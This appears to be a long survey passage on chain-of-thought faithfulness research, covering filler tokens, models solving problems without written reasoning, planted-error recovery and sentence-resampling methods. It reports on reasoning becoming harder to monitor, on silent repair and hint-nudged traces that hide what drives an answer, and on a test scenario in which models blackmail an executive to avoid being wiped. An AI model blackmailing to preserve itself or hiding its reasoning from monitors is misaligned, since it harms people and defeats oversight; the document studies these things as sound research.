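Filler doesn't help every strong model. The small changes for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, and for GPT-5.2 with counting, could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro was unusual in that counting made it much worse but repetition made it much better.

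Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score on 907 mostly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well, which suggests that the content of the filler hardly mattered. Greenblatt cautions that the problems involve a lot of arithmetic and that filler may help only with the arithmetic.

Written reasoning still helped far more than filler. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could reason at length, a gain of about 45 points, compared with about 6 from filler. But deleting the trace from a model that benefits from filler removes computation as well as words, and some of the lost accuracy may come from the lost computation. Filler of the same length would make a useful second comparison, provided that it doesn't disturb the model as it did Gemini 3 Pro.

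Models have since become much better at answering without a reasoning trace. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, describes its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written working, including problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier managed problems estimated to take the same student about 6 minutes.

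Better training on ordinary text seems to be one cause. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a trace when their base model has a lower perplexity. The base model is the network after it has learned to predict text and before further training. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design also helped.

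If this continues, rerunning the 2023 tests on the same questions will show less and less reliance on the trace, even if models use their traces on hard problems just as much as before. A fair test needs problems that the model can't solve without a trace, like those METR selected for its clues. For the strongest models, these problems now have to be much harder than a school science question.

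## Planting errors in reasoning models and watching for recovery

Unlike the assistant that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023, a reasoning model may write thousands of words after a planted mistake, and it often writes "wait" and reworks a step. Reasoning models are also better at finding mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) compared how well models find the first wrong step in a finished solution. In multistep arithmetic, the reasoning model QwQ-32B found it 90% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4, which has no separate reasoning stage.

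When researchers plant an error in a reasoning model, an unchanged answer may just mean that the model corrected the mistake. So they also look at how the model recovers and how much extra text it needs.

### Open and silent repair

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied recovery in three models that came out before the first reasoning models. They took correct solutions to maths word problems, changed one number in each, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Annotators then read every continuation that still reached the right answer. They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or immediately wrote the right value. They called it unfaithful if the model reached the right answer without any such repair in the text. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of school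 maths problems, as shares of all continuations:

| Model | Error | Recovered | Openly (faithful) | Silently (unfaithful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 too high | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 too high | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 too high | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 too high | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1 too high | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama-3 70B | 101 too high | 79% | 7% | 72% |

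All three models recovered more often from larger errors, GPT-4 by repairing more of them openly and the other two mostly by repairing more of them silently. Yee and colleagues conclude that open and silent repair have different mechanisms. For Llama-3, larger errors made both kinds of repair more common, so the paper's claim that whatever made one more common made the other less common does not always hold.

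Recovery also depended on the surrounding text. GPT-4 recovered 95% of the time when the correct number had already appeared earlier, 79% when the wrong number was the result of a new calculation, and 26% when the wrong result appeared twice. This fits Gao's suggestion that a model compares the places where a number occurs. Claude 3 Opus recovered 70% of the time from a wrong result in an otherwise clean trace, and 99% of the time when Yee and colleagues had also replaced ten characters of the earlier text at random. Almost all of these recoveries were silent, so Claude may have stopped relying on a trace that looked damaged.

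Open and silent repair are hard to tell apart automatically. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, had a language model classify 15,336 continuations in which a planted error had not led to a wrong answer. Across four versions of the instructions, the share that the model labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators, who sorted 500 continuations into silent repair, open repair and wrong answers, agreed on 97% of them. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs in unedited traces, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

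### Starting the trace with someone else's thoughts

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's ability to recognise a bad thought with its ability to get away from one. The main experiments used five R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller networks on R1's output. They have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The 2,064 questions covered maths, science and coding, and Yang and colleagues paired them with four kinds of unhelpful thought:

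- Uninformative thoughts ramble ("let me break this down step by step") without mentioning anything specific to the question.
- Irrelevant thoughts are traces for a completely different question.
- Misdirecting thoughts are traces for a slightly altered question, such as one that asks for $p(6)$ instead of $p(8)$.
- Incorrect thoughts are traces in which a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters tried to solve the right question and got it wrong.

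They first showed each model a question with one of these thoughts and asked whether the thought was useful. Most models recognised the first three kinds well, and the large ones were nearly perfect on irrelevant thoughts. All the models struggled badly to recognise incorrect thoughts. The instructions made the task easier by naming the flaw to look for. For an irrelevant thought, for example, the model had to say whether it solved the given question or a different one.

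Yang and colleagues then prefilled the model's own trace with the same thoughts, leaving out the closing tag so that the model could keep thinking. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by as much as 92% of its original value. So a model would often continue an irrelevant trace prefilled as its own reasoning, even though it easily recognised the trace as irrelevant when asked about it.

The full-length thoughts may overstate the problem because they typically end with a final answer, after which a model would normally stop reasoning, so they leave little room for recovery. This doesn't apply to the short versions, which contain only the first 10% of an irrelevant trace. With these, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues found similar trends in two other families of reasoning models.

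To see what went wrong, they read 60 runs of the 70-billion-parameter model that started with a short irrelevant thought:

| Outcome | What the model did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question | 16 |
| Right answer | Returned to the question only after the trace, while writing the answer | 9 |
| Right answer | Got it right by chance | 5 |
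| Wrong answer | Continued in the style of the irrelevant thought | 28 |
| Wrong answer | Returned to the question but made a mistake | 2 |

In 29 of the 30 failures, the model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once, but it only rechecked details of the wrong problem.

Yang and colleagues observe that larger models were more likely to continue a short irrelevant thought. This might be a side effect of being better at continuing text, since good continuations usually stay on topic, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

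### Changing the result but not the steps

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) left the reasoning correct and changed only digits in its results. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. They changed the 388 to 389 and gave the trace back to R1 with the question, describing it as "your previous thought". The edited trace was part of the prompt, not a prefill, so R1 started a new trace and could recheck everything.

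R1 wrote out the multiplication again and added up the partial products. Every total was correct until the last addition, where it wrote 389 instead of 388. It apparently copied the altered result instead of the one its own steps led to.

Cui and colleagues measured this with a score. If $D$ is the number of digits they changed and $C$ is the number of those changes that appear in the model's answer, the score is

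$r = \dfrac{D}{2D - C}$.

It is 0.5 if the model adopts none of the changed digits and 1 if it adopts all of them, so with one changed digit, an average of 0.75 means the model adopted the changed digit half the time.

On word problems with one changed digit, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. But there were only six problems, and R1 stopped without answering three of them. The arithmetic tests were also few, because Cui and colleagues had to read most of the output themselves. These tests show that strong models sometimes adopt an altered result, but they are too small to show how often this happens.

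The models adopted the altered result less often when more of its digits were wrong. One model detected that its total differed from the earlier one by $3,000 and kept its own. Models that adopted the altered result often shortened their reasoning, sometimes by more than 60%. On the word problems, o3-mini adopted none of the altered results, and it took longer than it had without the altered trace.

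One possible explanation, from *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), is that a model reading a finished trace tends to take its answer from wherever the trace states one. Garcia gave models solutions to school maths problems in which the working was correct but the final line stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so in 30% and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%.

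Tests that corrupt different parts of a trace can overstate the importance of the last reasoning steps if the trace includes the line that states the answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of the solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 points. Without the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the large drop came mainly from that line.

R1 has 671 billion parameters and still adopted altered results, so size can't be the whole explanation. How much work it takes to check a result probably matters too. A model with 32 billion parameters can easily check a school maths problem, but multiplying an eight-digit number by a seven-digit one takes many steps even for a model that can do it.

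### Editing a model's own trace

Von Recum and colleagues edited each model's own reasoning traces. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition maths problems that all the models had solved. They cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits there, and had the same model finish it eight times. Including another 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, they collected 2.9 million continuations.

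A model counted as robust on an edited trace if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. By this standard, most models were close to perfect after most edits. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. Even after five wrong steps with reasoning in between, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still got more than 99% right.

Models often needed extra text to recover. The table shows how much longer or shorter the traces became, not counting the inserted text. The median and mean are across the nine models.

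| Edit | Median change in length | Mean change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +6% | +50% |
| Paraphrase the whole trace so far | −37% | +28% |
| Replace a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | +229% |
| Insert random characters into a step | +18% | +86% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% | +58% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +20% | +64% |
| Replace a step with the start of an unrelated trace | +35% | +96% |

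The means are much higher mainly because of one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces more than quadrupled in length after every edit, even when the edit was a correct step. For a typical model, recovering from a wrong step added little to the trace, while an irrelevant paragraph made it more than twice as long. The opposite signs for paraphrasing have a similar cause. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven models but more than tripled the length of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama-Nemotron-8B.

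Von Recum and colleagues also had one model finish another's edited trace. When QwQ-32B continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces, it was robust on 97% of them, compared with 99% of its own. When the smaller model continued QwQ-32B's traces, it was robust on 67%, compared with 65% of its own. So recovery depended mostly on which model continued the trace.

### Why the results differ

Yang and colleagues found that models often fail to recover, and von Recum and colleagues found that they nearly always do. Their experiments differ in several ways at once:

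| | Yang and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose trace | Another model's, or one for another question | DeepSeek-R1's, for all tested models | The tested model's own |
| How much they changed | Everything before the model began to write | One to six digits of a result | One step, or all the text so far when paraphrasing |
| Where | Start of the trace | Results, in a trace inside the prompt | Five points from 10% to 90% |
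| Which problems | Whole test sets, compared with unedited runs | Ones the tested model had solved | Ones all nine models had solved |

Which model wrote the trace seems to matter less than one might expect. QwQ-32B did well when it continued a trace by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Yang and colleagues took their incorrect thoughts from a model that was also of that size and family. But QwQ-32B received the first 30% of a trace that had originally led to the right answer, with one edit at the end, while the models in Yang's experiment received a complete trace that led to a wrong answer.

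The amount and position of the inserted text may explain much of the difference. Both groups inserted irrelevant reasoning. In von Recum's experiment, it came after the model had written at least a tenth of its own trace, and this opening often restates the problem. A typical model followed the unrelated topic for a few sentences, then wrote that it had gone off track and returned to the question. In Yang's experiment, the irrelevant thought came first, so only the user's question stated the task.

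Von Recum and colleagues criticise Yang's design as unrealistic and closer to an attack on the prompt, because it contains none of the model's own reasoning. The design is a poor guide to how models handle their own errors, but it does test what happens when someone else controls the start of a trace, as an attacker or a developer might.

The choice of problems also favours recovery in von Recum's experiment. Even the smallest model had solved every problem, so the problems were probably easy for the 32-billion-parameter models, which could redo a damaged step without much trouble. Using solved problems makes sense because a wrong answer is then more likely to come from the edit, but it leaves open how well the models would recover on problems they can only just solve.

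Jia and Mu provide evidence on this. They changed one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary chat model, deleted the rest and let the model continue. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer rose with the difficulty of the task:

| Task | Accuracy without edits | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 87% | 4% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 75% | 22% |
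| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 58% | 41% |

The type of error wasn't the main cause, since wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 4% of cases on GSM8K but in 65% on long arithmetic expressions. The 41% rate of wrong answers for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because human annotators found a rate of 24% in a random sample where the automatic labels gave 44%. The annotators still found more wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%).

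Jia and Mu also tested a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gave a wrong answer in only 3% to 17% of cases, depending on the task. They attribute these low rates to its training. But they edited the solution that the model writes after it finishes reasoning, so the original reasoning was still in the context. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle an error within its reasoning.

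### Later steps have less influence

Early errors do more harm than late ones, even though they leave a model more room to recover. In Jia and Mu's experiments, an error a quarter of the way through the trace led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% for an error in the middle and 22.5% for one three quarters of the way through. This is partly because more steps can build on an early error, and probably also because a model has often settled on its answer well before the trace ends.

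Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where this happens. They used early answering, as Lanham and colleagues had, and recorded the model's confidence in its answer after each sentence. If $p_i$ is the confidence after $i$ sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$

The rise was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, the boundary was closer to the middle of the trace than to its end, but its position varied by model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could answer without a trace, so these figures cover only problems where the trace helped.

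They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 and asked for the answer immediately. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

The comparison isn't quite even. When Scalena and colleagues made changes before the boundary, they removed the rest of the trace, so no later text repeated the correct numbers. When they made changes after it, they left the whole first part intact. Still, the second half of a trace evidently influences the answer much less than its length suggests.

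Much of the text after the boundary is hedging and rechecking, which Scalena and colleagues call epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But in the traces they corrupted, the model's answer at the boundary already matched its final one, so no later check had permanently changed it. If the model rechecks its work and finds no error, its answer stays the same, even if it would have acted on an error.

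Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, place the decline later. They corrupted single steps in short solutions by three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, deleted the rest of the solution and measured how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell. According to them, a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through and then drops, but their detailed results vary more. On a logic task with 16 steps, influence peaked at the last step for two of the three models, so it never declined. They also acknowledge that, because they deleted the rest of the solution, a small fall in confidence may mean either that the step didn't matter or that the earlier steps were already sufficient.

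Weak dependence on earlier steps can also be a sign of faulty reasoning. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces for the same prompts, measuring how strongly each part of the text depends on earlier parts. In the network's deeper layers, the closing summary of a correct trace still depended on several earlier steps, while that of an incorrect trace depended mostly on itself and the last few steps. This is a correlation, so the weak dependence may result from the failure rather than cause it.

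### Do expressions of doubt help?

Von Recum and colleagues think models recover largely by expressing doubt, with phrases like "wait" or "let me check". In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after noise or a planted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that later reached the right answer.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. An ordinary chat model rewrote the trace so far, and only 7% of the sentences in its version expressed doubt. The reasoning model then continued in the same style, expressing doubt in 8% of its sentences. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though it planted no error. It had barely affected accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments, but their traces were only four sentences long and probably contained little doubt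 to remove.

This doesn't prove that the missing doubt caused the errors. Paraphrasing was the only one of the seven edits that changed more than one step, so the unfamiliar style or a lost detail could also have contributed. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was unchanged.

They tested doubt more directly by adding the word "Wait" after each edit to the logic problems. The effect depended on the edit and its position. These are the changes in the share of traces on which the models were robust:

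| Edit | At 10% of the trace | At 90% of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an unrelated trace | +20.5 points | +6.7 points |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +3.2 points | +1.4 points |
| Paraphrase | +3.0 points | +0.2 points |
| False fact | +1.1 points | +0.4 points |
| Wrong step | +0.9 points | +0.6 points |

The word helped most when a model was on the wrong topic. It made little difference after wrong steps and false facts, probably because the models already recovered from most of them.

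Yang and colleagues tried adding a longer cue, "But wait, let me think again", after the unhelpful thoughts they planted. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, but only to about half its normal level at most. A prompt instruction to look for and correct mistakes had almost no effect. A cue at the point of the error may work better because the model has to continue directly from it.

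*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that words like "wait", "hmm" and "however" can also trap a model in needless reflection. In 6,023 responses by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, those with wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as those with right answers. When Ding and colleagues suppressed the words, accuracy on competition maths barely fell and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. When they inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the model became about 100 times as likely to write another within the next 20 tokens. Some responses kept rechecking a correct result until they reached the length limit.

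The higher count in wrong answers is weak evidence, because hard problems can produce both more doubt and more errors. The suppression experiment is stronger evidence, but it used a single small model, the same one that recovered worst in von Recum's tests. Its traces also contained no planted errors, so there was less for rechecking to correct. The two results are compatible because rechecking can help a model recover from a planted error and still waste effort when the trace has none.

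Even in a damaged trace, doubt helps only if the model questions the right thing. The failed runs that Yang and colleagues read by hand contained many second thoughts, but nearly all were about the wrong problem. Researchers could measure how much recovery depends on doubt by planting an error and then suppressing the doubt words. Neither Ding and colleagues nor von Recum and colleagues did this.

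## Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen sentence

A planted error shows how a model copes with damaged reasoning, but not which of its own sentences led it to an answer. Deleting sentences one at a time doesn't show this well either. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted single steps, or replaced them with filler, and left the rest of the trace in place. This revealed little, probably because the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps.

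Resampling avoids both problems because the model generates all of the text itself and resampling discards the original later steps, which could reveal the answer.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) scored individual sentences this way in *Thought Anchors*. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and chose ten competition maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because no sentence can make much difference to the result if the model always gets the problem right. For each problem, they took one trace that ended in a right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

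### A turning point in one trace

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In one trace, the model was on course to answer 20 until sentence 13, where it began to convert the number to decimal and then to binary.

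To measure the effect of sentence 13, Bogdan and colleagues did the following:

1. They kept the question and the first 12 sentences, let the model write the rest 100 times, and recorded the final answers.
2. They did the same with the first 13 sentences.
3. They compared the two sets of answers.

The share of right answers fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13.

Early answering, the older method of Lanham and colleagues, doesn't detect this jump because it makes the model answer immediately. At sentence 13 the model has started a conversion but has no result yet to use in its answer.

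Across the 20 traces, calculations changed the answer most under early answering. Under resampling, plans and expressions of doubt mattered most, including sentences where the model went back on an earlier step, while calculations and recalled facts mattered less. This makes sense if the arithmetic mostly follows once the model has decided what to calculate. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

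### Two measures of importance

Let $S_i$ be the $i$-th sentence of the trace, and let $T_i$ be whatever the model writes in its place when it regenerates the text from that point. Let $p(A_{S_i})$ be the distribution of final answers when $S_i$ stays, and $p(A'_{S_i})$ the distribution when the model writes a new sentence there. The simpler measure, resampling importance, is the difference between the two:

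$\text{importance}_r(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(A'_{S_i}) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\,]$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p \parallel q\,] = \sum_a p(a) \ln \dfrac{p(a)}{q(a)}$

It is zero if the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time without it. Treating all wrong answers as one, the divergence is

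$0.5 \ln \dfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \dfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$ nats.

A fall from 90% to 88% gives a score of only about 0.002 nats. The drop is 20 times smaller, but the score is about 240 times smaller, so very small scores may still correspond to a drop of a few percentage points.

Resampling importance can understate how much a sentence matters, because the model often writes the same thing again. Suppose that 70 of the 100 new continuations start with a sentence that means the same as $S_i$, and that 90% of these end in the right answer. The other 30 start with a different idea, and 50% of them end in the right answer. Accuracy across all 100 is then 78%, and the score is 0.06, even though accuracy is 50% when the idea is missing from that point.

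Bogdan and colleagues therefore define a second measure, counterfactual importance, which uses only the continuations that start with a different idea:

$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\,]$

The symbol $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. In the example, this measure gives 0.51 instead of 0.06. Bogdan and colleagues compared sentences using an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. They counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below 0.8, where the maximum is 1.

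Resampling importance measures how much it mattered that the model wrote the chosen sentence instead of what it would usually have written at that point. Counterfactual importance comes closer to measuring what would have happened if the model had produced a different idea.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, illustrate the gap with a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly whichever step it restarts from. Resampling a step that works out part of the expression therefore doesn't change the answer, though a different result at that step might have led to a wrong one. They consider the lack of change informative because it shows that the step was predictable.

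They object to the divergence itself. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence moved the model towards an answer or away from it. The high scores for expressions of doubt, for example, don't show whether doubt helped. The divergence also responds to changes among irrelevant answers. If a model is right 90% of the time with and without a sentence, but its two most common wrong answers swap frequencies, from 8% and 2% to 2% and 8%, the score is 0.08 nats. That is higher than the score in the example where accuracy fell from 90% to 78%.

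Du and colleagues instead use a signed difference, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. It is the share of continuations starting after the sentence that reach a given answer, minus the share starting before the sentence that reach it. In one trace, two sentences raised the possibility of an error, one in the problem set-up and the other in the coordinates of a point. The sentence about the set-up changed nothing, but the one about the coordinates led the model to a sign error and raised the share of continuations with its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%.

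Such steps are rare. When Qwen3-1.7B worked on maths problems with its reasoning stage off, only 1.8% of steps changed the share by clearly more than 10 percentage points. The proportion was even lower with the reasoning stage on.

Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects later ones. One problem in *Thought Anchors* asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. In one trace, the model rechecked its work but still got the answer wrong. Its remark that the result seemed quite large made each of five later rechecking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s made one of those five 22 points less likely.

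Bogdan and colleagues compared these links with the results of blocking the model's attention to one sentence and measuring the effect on later ones. The two sets of results agreed in 19 of 20 traces, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. The researchers expected some disagreement because blocking attention aims to capture only direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

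### Removing an idea until it stays away

Counterfactual importance ensures only that the next sentence differs from the original. If the model writes the missing idea again later, the measure understates the original sentence's importance.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues addressed this by removing the idea repeatedly. They regenerate the trace from the chosen sentence and search the new text for the sentence most similar to the original. If it is similar enough, they regenerate from that sentence, and they repeat this until the idea no longer comes back. They define the idea's resilience as the number of rounds it survives.

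They then define a stricter measure of importance, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only continuations where the idea never reappears:

$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid E_i) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\,]$

Here $E_i$ is the condition that every new sentence from position $i$ onwards differs in meaning from $S_i$.

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a fictional scenario that Anthropic researchers devised. An AI system called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Their traces often contain remarks about survival, which could naturally be read as the motive.

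The study tested four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. It used 20 traces from each model that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence of the traces by its function.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two outcomes and the model blackmailed 90% of the time, that would be a change of about 1 to 2.5 percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences that set out a plan scored higher on counterfactual++, while the simpler counterfactual measure gave similar scores to every kind of sentence.

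Macar and colleagues conclude that the remarks about survival were more like rationalisations than causes. The labelling somewhat strengthens this result, because any plan that emphasised survival counted as self-preservation and not as planning. Inserting sentences about self-preservation also had almost no effect.

But in every continuation, the model could still read about the wipe in the emails, so it could act to avoid being wiped without ever writing that it wanted to survive. The experiment shows that the sentences mattered little, but it doesn't rule out the motive. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on self-preservation is not definitive.

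The high score for planning is less informative than it looks, because the stricter measure selects continuations by what the model writes later in them. As an invented example, suppose an experimenter removes a sentence that plans the threat, and 80 of 100 new continuations still end in blackmail. In 78 of those 80, the model states the plan again before acting on it. In two of the other 20, it states the plan and then drops it. Keeping only the continuations without the plan leaves 2 with blackmail and 18 without, so the blackmail rate appears to fall to 10%, although it was 80% across all the continuations after the sentence was removed. A model that never writes down a plan will rarely carry it out, so plans are bound to score highly on this measure.

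This kind of selection probably doesn't explain the low scores for self-preservation. If anything, continuations that never mention survival are likely to be less drastic, which would have raised the score.

### Resampled sentences against foreign ones

Macar and colleagues also compared on-policy and off-policy edits in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They wanted to add thoughts that might deter the model, such as doubt, a question about ethics, a pause or an alternative. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, other models' traces, and the same model's traces from other runs. For the on-policy edits, they picked suitable sentences from what the model itself wrote at the chosen position.

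The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, whatever their source. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Macar and colleagues made these edits at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace, but edits at random positions gave a similar pattern.

In Macar and colleagues' explanation, a foreign sentence triggers error correction, and the model ignores or overwrites it as irrelevant or not its own. They checked this by classifying what the model wrote immediately after each edit. It could ignore the new sentence, acknowledge it and carry on, or change its plan. They did the same for competition maths problems:

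| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored foreign sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. But foreign sentences still changed its immediate plan in 62% to 65% of cases, compared with 67% for resampled sentences. The model must therefore often have returned to blackmail later in the trace. The foreign sentences it ignored immediately can explain only a small part of the gap in final outcomes.

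In the maths experiments, by contrast, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a strategic one does. The advantage of on-policy text may therefore be specific to decisions like blackmail, so it isn't a reason to dismiss every experiment that uses foreign text.

Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. The off-policy examples are mostly generic, like "But I'm not sure." One of the resampled examples is "However, that's speculative", which the model wrote right after speculating that someone might have the executive's passcode. This is a real objection to the preceding thought, and it might work just as well if a person had written it. The explanation also fits a test in which Macar and colleagues had an AI agent compose sentences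 while it could see how probable the model found them. These sentences still worked less well than resampled ones, so high probability alone was evidently not enough.

The method may also favour positions where the model was already close to doubting its plan. Researchers can insert a handwritten sentence anywhere, but they can insert an on-policy expression of doubt only where at least one of the candidates contains it. This bias could also help explain why a later study, *Thought Editing*, found that on-policy resampling failed to steer models in all five of its settings.

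### Moving biased reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Resampling can also show how something a trace never mentions affects the reasoning. In the transplant test, Macar and colleagues took traces that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had written with a hint in the prompt but that never mentioned the hint. They moved the opening sentences of these traces to a prompt without the hint. The test used 40 questions, and the hint had raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points on each.

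As Macar and colleagues transplanted more sentences, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the rise. The model without the hint also didn't immediately reject the reasoning as flawed. The researchers call this nudged reasoning and think the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. Across all the traces they generated, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

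They contrast this with post-hoc reasoning, because the biased steps help produce the answer. If they are right, someone who reads the trace to detect deception may find no false statements, because the whole trace is slightly biased in one direction.

An independent replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gives exact figures. It first removed duplicates, since the original data had 47 entries but only 38 different questions. It then transplanted the 14-billion-parameter model's traces into two much smaller models:

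| Model that finished the trace | Questions | Hinted answer, no trace | Hinted answer, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (original data) | 28 | 30.3% | 99.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36 | 28.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 | 30.6% | 77.1% |

The full-trace figures are less striking than they look, because a trace usually ends by stating the answer, and Garcia found that models tend to adopt a stated answer.

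Even the gradual rise is weaker evidence than it appears. Macar and colleagues picked traces that ended in the hinted answer. Whichever answer a trace ends in has to become more likely at some point in the trace, with or without a hint. The model picked the hinted answer about 30% of the time when given no hint, so it could have written some of these traces without one.

For comparison, the replication also transplanted traces that the larger model had written without a hint and that ended in the right answer. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, these raised the share of right answers by 57 points, while the hinted traces raised the share of hinted answers by 63 points. This model seems to have followed whatever reasoning it received. Qwen3-1.7B was more selective, but it tended to reject traces that contradicted the answer it favoured without a trace, whether that answer was right or wrong.

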